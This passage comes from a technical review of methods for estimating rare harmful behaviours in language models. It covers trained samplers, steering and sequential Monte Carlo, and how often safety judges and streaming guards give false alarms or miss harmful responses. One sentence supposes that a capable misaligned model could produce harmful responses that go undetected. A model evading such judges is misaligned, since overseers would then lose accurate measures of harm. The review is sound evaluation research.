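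The responses collected for fine-tuning were far more informative than the sampler trained on them. At the largest budget, the median training set contained 1,221 hits, enough for a direct estimate with a relative error of about 3%. Even on the rarest task, about three million direct responses would contain roughly 30 hits and give a relative error of about 18%. Drawing more than 960 responses from the trained sampler would improve its estimate, but for a single question and feature, the evaluator would already have a good estimate from the training responses.

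Prompt selection takes much less compute, but so does a rough direct estimate. With 100,000 direct responses, 13 of the 21 tasks would have an expected count of at least 11 hits each, enough for a relative error of 30% or less. The other eight would have an expected count between one and six. Prompts may have an advantage for much rarer events, because writing and selecting them doesn't require hits from the base model. PosteriorBench doesn't test this, because it has no events rarer than 10⁻⁵.

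The errors closely followed the KL divergences. A sampler needs about exp(forward KL)/(hit rate) responses. By this rule, 1,394 of the 4,968 samplers that passed the 10% test needed fewer than 960 responses, and the median estimate from those 1,394 was 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated the probability, and the underestimates grew with the number of responses needed.

### The "get sandbagged" task

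In one task, the prompt is "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" and S is the set of responses that contain the swear word. The probability p(S) is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, so ln(1/p(S)) is 9.8. A sampler needs fewer responses than direct sampling only if its forward KL plus ln(1/hit rate) is below 9.8.

| Sampler | Hit rate | Forward KL | Forward KL + ln(1/hit rate) | Approximate responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
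| Direct sampling | 0.0056% | 0 | 9.8 | 18,000 |
| Fine-tuning on true hits | 18% | 3.1 | 4.8 | 120 |
| GFlowNet | 88% | 9.1 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| Mixture of 16 prompts | 26% | 14.2 | 15.5 | 6 million |
| CTL | 80% | 20.3 | 20.5 | 800 million |
| Best single prompt | 28% | 25.1 | 26.4 | 300 billion |
| Steering | 20% | 50.0 | 51.6 | over 10²² |

Steering's forward KL is at the cap, so the true value may be higher. The rule is too rough for precise predictions, so the huge numbers in the last column mean only that the sampler is useless for estimating this probability.

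Example responses show why a high hit rate is not enough. When the base model swears on this task, it usually does so in the middle of an ordinary dictionary-style explanation. The selected prompt produced angry rants instead, and steering produced strings of broken words and profanity. Both methods produce swearing thousands of times as often as the base model, but they almost never produce the dictionary-style responses that make up most of the base model's probability of swearing.

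Fine-tuning passes the test easily, but only if we leave out the 3.7 million inferences used to build the sampler. A direct estimate with a relative error of 10% takes about 1.8 million responses, half as many. The base-model responses among those 3.7 million inferences would contain about 175 hits on average, enough on their own to estimate the probability with an error of about 8%.

### Larger models and longer responses

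Xun and colleagues tested the training-free methods on two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with two features each. The KL divergences were again high. For Chinese characters in answers to the same question, steering had a reverse KL of 11.9 on the small model, 14.8 on Qwen3.8-27B and 37.5 on Gemma-4-31B-it. Training required too much compute to test at this scale, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would still perform best.

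They also tested the small model again on two behaviours that only a language-model judge can recognise: directly encouraging the user to commit suicide, and claiming to have a physical body. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, although the behaviours were not especially rare, with probabilities of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. One reason is that KL adds up over the tokens of a response. The suicide behaviour was also hard to elicit, and its hit rate never reached 10% with an explicit instruction.

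Fine-tuning used the hits among 3.4 million directly sampled responses, 696 for the first behaviour and 2,860 for the second. The model reached the required hit rate only late in training, after it had overfitted to those examples. Counting the hits in the same responses estimates the two judged probabilities to within about 4% and 2%.

### What the benchmark leaves out

PosteriorBench uses only yes-or-no labels, which removes the main advantage of some methods, including CTL as Zhao and colleagues originally used it. Xun and colleagues chose this restriction because someone has to design a useful graded score for each behaviour. Their results therefore apply to behaviours without such a score.

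Xun and colleagues also test CTL without resampling, drawing responses from the twisted model alone, because the benchmark requires every sampler to report its exact probability of producing a response. Resampling added little to the learned proposal in Zhao and colleagues' toxic-story experiment, but it can help greatly when many tokens each contribute a small part of the mismatch. CTL's KL of 20.3 on the "get sandbagged" task is therefore strong evidence against this proposal as an importance sampler, but much weaker evidence against twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

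Xun and colleagues also treat steering differently from the original method. Angell and colleagues tune the steering strength together with the mixing share and the switching point, whereas Xun and colleagues choose the steering setting first, then apply mixing and switching as a separate step. This step lowered both KL divergences for every method they applied it to. Steering may also suit harmful requests better than swear words, because a response to a harmful request often depends on whether the model begins by refusing.

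### Training without hits

The strongest evidence that training a sampler can save more compute than it uses comes from Yang and colleagues, whose method can start without any samples that contain the rare event. For single-token events, they train on the average log-probability of the target token, which is informative even when the token never appears.

On one GPU, training a proposal for ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small took 213 seconds, while sampling one response directly from the model took 0.0046 seconds. Training therefore took as long as generating about 46,000 direct responses. The ratio was the same for 50-token texts. Sampling from the trained proposal took about 10% longer per response than direct sampling.

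On these figures, the learned sampler takes less computation than direct sampling when p(S) is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. For 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth, direct sampling needs about 3/p(S) responses, because with fewer than three expected hits more than 5% of runs return zero. Below that probability, 3/p(S) exceeds 46,000. Across 80 combinations of model, text length and token, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the learned sampler reduced total computation by a median factor of 5,670.

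However, an informative signal does not guarantee a saving. Yang and colleagues gave the same signal to the random-walk method of Dorman and colleagues, along with 38% more computation than their own method used for training and drawing 128 samples. The random-walk method found no hits for the three events they tested with probabilities below 10⁻⁵. They also tried a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that used the signal to look two tokens ahead instead of training a twist. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of direct sampling, because resampling left too few distinct openings. The rival methods might do better if their own designers ran them, but the tests suggest that an important part of the saving came from training on gradients.

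Several PosteriorBench tasks also look for a particular word or character, so a similar signal should work there. The dispute over those tasks is partly about which information a method may use. For behaviours without an obvious signal, neither set of experiments shows a trained sampler using less compute than direct sampling for a single estimate. A training-free method such as that of Liu and colleagues avoids the compute spent on training, but it also depends on finding useful information in partial responses.

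### Spreading the cost over many estimates

The compute needed for training matters less if one sampler serves many prompts. Angell and colleagues used a single setting per model for all 313 harmful requests. For each model, their estimates took 313,000 responses, while the reference values from direct sampling took 3.13 million. Even if the search for a setting had taken another million responses, the total would have been less than half the number used for the reference values.

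The saving depends on the proposal working on prompts where nobody has checked it. Xun and colleagues found that steering's hit rate depended more on the behaviour than on the prompt. Across all 108 combinations, steering always reached the required hit rate for em dashes, profanity, repeated words and Chinese characters, and never did for the other three features. This is encouraging for reusing a proposal across prompts for the same behaviour. But steering also reached the required hit rate on the "get sandbagged" task, where its weights were useless.

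Reusing a proposal for a different event is less promising. Yang and colleagues took a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" and applied it to events that required additional tokens or accepted alternative ones. The error grew as the events became less similar to the original target.

Directly sampled responses can also be reused for new events without loss of accuracy. Xun and colleagues used the same 50 million responses per question for all seven features, and anyone can add another feature by relabelling the stored text. Direct sampling compares best with a trained sampler when there are many events and few prompts, and worst when there is one event and many prompts.

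When a developer updates the model, evaluators might also reuse the old sampler's responses by computing each one's probability under the new model, p′(y), which takes one scoring pass and no new generation. Averaging over all the old responses, with p′(y)/q(y) for each hit and zero for each miss, gives an unbiased estimate for the new model as long as q can produce every hit that the new model can. However, *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) notes that an unbiased importance-sampling estimate can have a higher variance than one from direct sampling. This could happen if safety training removes the common forms of a failure and leaves others that the old sampler rarely produces. Angell and colleagues built a separate proposal for each of their five models, so their results don't show how well an old proposal would work on an updated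 model.

### When the samples are the goal

Training a sampler saves inferences much sooner when researchers need the rare responses themselves, to read or train on, than when they need only a probability estimate. On the "get sandbagged" task, fine-tuning took 3.7 million inferences, which would have produced about 210 hits by direct sampling. The fine-tuned sampler produces a hit in about every six responses, compared with one in 18,000 for the base model. Collecting 10,000 hits would take about 178 million responses by direct sampling, but fewer than four million inferences with the fine-tuned sampler, including those used to train it.

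These hits are only approximate posterior samples, but they are more than copies of the training data. Fine-tuning gave a lower KL divergence in both directions than drawing at random from the same stored hits, on every task and at all three budgets compared. Yang and colleagues suggest that such samples could show which kinds of failure a model is most likely to produce and help guide alignment work. The samples must be realistic for that use, which rules out the steered responses on this task. However, they can still be useful with errors in the weights that would ruin a probability estimate.

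### The cost of one evaluation

This accounting is much easier for single-token events. Wu and Hilton's ITGIS uses 65,536 model calls per target, and those calls both adapt the proposal and produce the estimate, so there are no separate training calls to count. For an event that depends on a whole response, every training example takes many calls.

Yang and colleagues train on 300 batches of 128 responses. A ten-token response takes ten calls to generate and two more to score, so training takes about 460,000 calls, seven times the ITGIS budget. With 50-token responses, training takes about two million calls. In PosteriorBench, fine-tuning caught up with the training-free methods at a million inferences, which correspond to as many as 50 million calls, or about 760 times the ITGIS budget.

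Counting calls overstates the difference in arithmetic. During generation, a model can store its earlier results and process only one new token per call, whereas each ITGIS call processes a whole input of 21 to 34 tokens. But generation is slow because the calls for one response have to run one after another.

Detecting many whole-response events also requires a judge, which ITGIS does not need. Angell and colleagues point out that better judges may use more computation, which would make methods that need fewer responses more attractive. Methods that learn from hits save less of this computation, because they also need the judge to find their training examples.

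## Events defined by a judgement about meaning

When an event depends on what a response means, a judge decides whether it has occurred. "The probability of a harmful response" can then refer to three quantities:

- The *judged probability* is the chance that the judge's score reaches a chosen threshold.
- The *expected score* is the average of the judge's score over the base model's responses. Sequential Monte Carlo estimates this when the potential is a classifier's probability instead of 0 or 1.
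- The *true rate* is the chance that a careful human reader would call the response harmful.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a judge labels a response harmful. They acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that go undetected.

The expected score can be far from the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. In the toxic-story experiments, the base model's expected score was about 0.01, while the probability of a score above 0.99 was a few in a million. Stories below the threshold accounted for nearly all of the expected score.

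The expected score equals the true rate if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that humans would judge 20% of the responses scored 0.2 to be harmful, and likewise for every other score. For rare events, calibration matters most for low scores. If a classifier gives every harmless response a score of 0.001, the expected score stays near 0.001 even if the true rate is far lower.

The true rate depends on the instructions that human readers receive. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, people rated responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its advice would never work. Readers also disagree with each other. Two experts labelled 270 responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) and reached a Cohen's kappa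 of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When most hits are false alarms

Write θ for the true rate, r for the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of harmful responses that it flags) and f for its *false-positive rate* (the share of harmless responses that it flags). Then

judged probability = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

Suppose θ = 10⁻⁶, r = 0.9 and f = 10⁻⁴. The judged probability is 9 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Only about one in 112 hits is real.

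No sampler can correct this error, because it comes from the definition of the event. A better sampler would only estimate the judged probability, 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, more precisely, and one that matched the posterior perfectly would still produce harmless responses 99% of the time. Safety training that reduced the true rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ would also lower the judged probability by only 7%.

Recent human audits of judges found false-positive rates much higher than 10⁻⁴. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge of responses from assistants with and without long-term memory. *SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge on 500 responses from models that process audio. The last row of the table is partly reconstructed from the published precision.

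| Audit | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 10 of 75 (13%) | about 26 of 195 (13%) |

These samples contain many unsafe and borderline responses, and a judge probably makes far fewer mistakes on the plain refusals that a safe model usually gives. But audits of this size cannot show that f is as low as 10⁻⁴. If a judge flagged none of 772 safe responses, that would only rule out values of f above about 0.4%. Ruling out values above 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 safe responses with no false alarms.

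False alarms can easily outnumber correct flags when harm is uncommon. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,435 responses to benign prompts. Automated judges flagged 352 of them as harmful, but human annotators found only 45 that were, so at least 87% of the flags were wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the audit most relevant to rare harmful responses, because it selected responses with the same StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used on their 313 harmful requests, at an equivalent cutoff. Humans confirmed 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for confirmed and unconfirmed responses.) Estimates from this judge can therefore be several times too high, but 22% shouldn't be used to correct estimates for ordinary requests, because many of the responses came from attacks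 that distort the prompt or the output.

The audit also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these responses, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. This was an unusually hard test, since StrongREJECT had already flagged every response. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because for several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels.

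Error rates from one task may not apply to another. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the model Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when given no examples, while ChatGPT had more false alarms than missed violations. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared safety judges on 35,508 responses and found that their agreement with reference labels varied with query type and risk category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise violent content better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

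### Auditing the hits

Human readers can correct for false positives by checking a sample of the hits. If the hits came from a proposal distribution, the audit has to use their importance weights. Suppose a run produces 90 real hits with a weight of 10⁻⁶ each and 10 false alarms with a weight of 10⁻⁴ each. An unweighted audit would confirm 90% of the hits, but only about 8% of the estimated probability comes from real hits, because the false alarms have much larger weights.

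The simplest procedure is to draw hits for the audit, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Every label then counts equally:

corrected estimate = (judged estimate) · (share of audited hits that humans confirm)

If the original estimate is unbiased, so is the corrected estimate of the probability that a response is harmful and the judge flags it. When 22% of the weighted hits are real, about 350 labels keep the error from the audit to 10%, but when only 0.9% are real, it takes about 11,000. If one hit carries half the total weight, half the result depends on its label, so a reader should check it carefully.

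*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the image-sharing company Pinterest runs daily to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. The system samples items with many views and high risk scores more often, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Humans check a random subsample from the same draw, because a separately chosen test set could give the wrong weighted error rates. When an estimate jumps, experts first review the flagged items that influenced it most.

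The standard alternative to auditing hits is the Rogan–Gladen formula from 1978, which solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

θ = (judged probability − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the formula to language-model judges and estimate r and f from human-labelled examples. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, those examples must be representative of the responses under study, and uncertainty about r and f carries over into the corrected rate.

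For very rare events, this uncertainty makes the result unreliable. In the example with a true rate of 10⁻⁶, an estimate of f that is 1% too high makes the corrected rate negative, and one 1% too low more than doubles it. Measuring f to within 1% would require about 10,000 false positives, which means labelling 100 million harmless responses. Auditing the hits takes far fewer labels because it directly estimates the share of hits that are real, without subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The formula works much better when the judged probability is well above f. Dobi and colleagues correct their figure only when f is at least about a tenth of it.

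Neither method finds the harmful responses that the judge misses. In the example, a perfect audit of the hits gives an estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 10% too low. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.2, the estimate would be one fifth of the true value. The Rogan–Gladen formula can adjust for a known sensitivity, but not if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, concludes that a judged rate of zero does not bound the true rate without independent human labels.

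To find harmful responses that the judge missed, someone has to read responses that it passed. In the example, the base model produces a missed harmful response only once in ten million attempts. A proposal can make such responses more common, and the evaluator can apply the usual weights to any that turn up. But a proposal tuned on the judge's verdicts may rarely produce them. Lowering the score threshold and auditing the additional hits can find harmful responses that scored just below the original threshold, sometimes among samples already stored, but it can't find those that scored zero.

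### Guiding a response before its meaning is clear

Sequential Monte Carlo needs a score for each partial response, but a judge's scores may be unreliable before the response is complete. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on comparisons between complete texts may give arbitrary scores to partial ones, because the training doesn't constrain those scores. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) likewise found that using existing reward models to score partial texts leads to poor choices of continuation. A sampler guided by such scores would copy and drop particles arbitrarily.

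One remedy is to train on partial texts. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes RAD, which cuts each labelled text at every token and gives each opening the label of the whole text. The best prediction for an opening is then the average label of the training texts that begin with it. This resembles a twist function, except that it reflects how the training texts continue and not how the base model would. RAD also gives longer openings more weight, whereas a rare-event sampler needs good scores early on. In a 100-token text, the complete text counts 100 times as much as the first token.

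Developers face a related problem with *streaming guards*, classifiers that stop a harmful response while the model is still writing it. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a detector trained on full responses did clearly worse on partial ones. A monitor trained for partial responses detected about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%.

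Good early detection may not help a sampler, though. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that the harmful responses in typical collections almost always start out harmful, which lets a guard do well by looking only at the prompt. When an evaluator fixes the prompt, all particles share it, so a guard that responds mainly to the prompt gives them all about the same score and provides no guidance.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, which comes closer to a twist function because it is trained to predict the future risk of a partial response. An earlier guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, looks for the first unsafe token and treats everything before it as safe. That suits moderation, but in a sampler it would rate every particle as safe until the event had already happened. Even a good forecast of risk may need adjusting for the base model, since an opening that often leads to harm in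 one model may almost never do so in another.

Some events have no early signs. A medical answer may be dangerous because it never mentions a fatal drug interaction, but a sentence at the end could still supply the warning. Until the end of the answer, the chance of the event may be almost the same for every particle, so guidance helps no more than in Wu and Hilton's single-token problem.

### Graded scores and yes-or-no labels

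With a yes-or-no label, a firm refusal and a nearly complete set of dangerous instructions count equally as misses, so samplers learn more easily from graded scores.

But a graded score also reflects its designer's guess about the intermediate stages that lead to the event. A scale from refusal to full compliance suits requests that the model refuses to varying degrees. It is a poor guide when the model answers an innocent question and includes dangerous advice, because such a response may never pass through partial refusal.

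A judge's scale may be too coarse to provide much guidance. StrongREJECT has only five possible scores. If the top two count as harmful, a splitting method has at most three thresholds to pass. For an event of probability 10⁻⁶, the chance of passing each one would average one in a hundred, while such methods often aim for one in ten.

It is also unclear how well these scores measure severity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between judges' scores and the human ratings from 1 to 5, even after averaging several judges. The test covered only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it doesn't show whether scores can distinguish a refusal from a partial answer, the first distinction a sampler needs.

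An evaluator can guide sampling with a graded score that is never zero, as with a learned twist, and use a yes-or-no decision in the final weight. A badly designed scale then affects only the variance of the estimate. If the graded score is the final potential, the evaluator estimates an expected score rather than the event's probability, and changing the scale changes the answer.

### Severity levels over random prompts

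*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of sequential Monte Carlo to graded severity. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only the text of a model's responses, so it works through a commercial interface. The prompt is random, as in Wu and Hilton's work, but the event depends on the whole response.

The method first needs a distribution over prompts. To sample a prompt, it draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and uses them to compute 40 points in the embedding space of a small *surrogate* model. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens. No step makes the tokens form a sensible sentence, so Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures and not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

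The procedure then works through rising severity levels:

1. Draw 200 prompts. If at least 20 lead to the event, report the share and stop.
2. Otherwise, continue to 1,000 prompts and set a threshold that the most severe 10% of responses reach.
3. Start a random walk from each of those 100 prompts. Change its underlying numbers slightly at each step, and reject any change that takes the response below the threshold. This adds 900 prompts.
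4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the responses are in the event. The estimate is 0.1 for each completed threshold, multiplied by the share of responses in the event at the last level.

RARETRAP measures severity with a rule rather than a language-model judge. The measure is either the length of the response or a repetition score based on how few of its two-, three- and four-token phrases are distinct. The two events are a response of at least 20,000 tokens and a repetition score of at least 0.99. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both events, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone. The table gives some of their estimates.

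| Model | Surrogate | At least 20,000 tokens | Extreme repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | itself | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | itself | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻² |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.2 × 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻² |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.6 × 10⁻² | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
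| GPT-5.4, highest effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10⁻² | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | – |

Changing the surrogate can change an estimate more than fiftyfold, because it changes the prompts. Estimates for different models are therefore comparable only if they use the same surrogate and settings. Even then, other parts of a commercial service can affect the result. For example, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

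The headline claim that RARETRAP needs as few as 200 evaluations applies to events with a probability of at least 0.1, for which the method is just direct sampling. Sixteen of the 40 open-weight tests were of this kind. For GPT-5.4, direct sampling with the same 1,900 evaluations would have found about 25 hits, enough for a relative error of 20%, so RARETRAP could save few evaluations. Its advantage is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 3,700 direct samples would have produced only one hit on average.

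The method's averages agreed with direct sampling in all four configurations where Eshra and colleagues compared them, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered. In their tests of open-weight models, they always chose the most probable token, so each prompt had one fixed response. The two commercial models sampled their responses at random, so responses to the same prompt could fall on either side of a threshold.

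The thresholds also show that a graded score can hide a nearly yes-or-no event. For OLMo-3-7B, they rose from 479 tokens to 992 and then to 20,000. A response that failed to stop usually ran to the limit the researchers set. In one test with Qwen3-14B and only 100 underlying numbers, some thresholds did not rise from one level to the next, and the paper reports no probability for that test. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias the estimates and that their method does not correct for them.

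If a fallible judge replaced the length rule, each level would keep the prompts whose responses the judge scored highest, whether or not those responses were harmful. With the error rates of the earlier example, about 99% of the final hits would be false alarms. Prompts made of random tokens could make the judge err more often if they produce responses unlike any in its training data.
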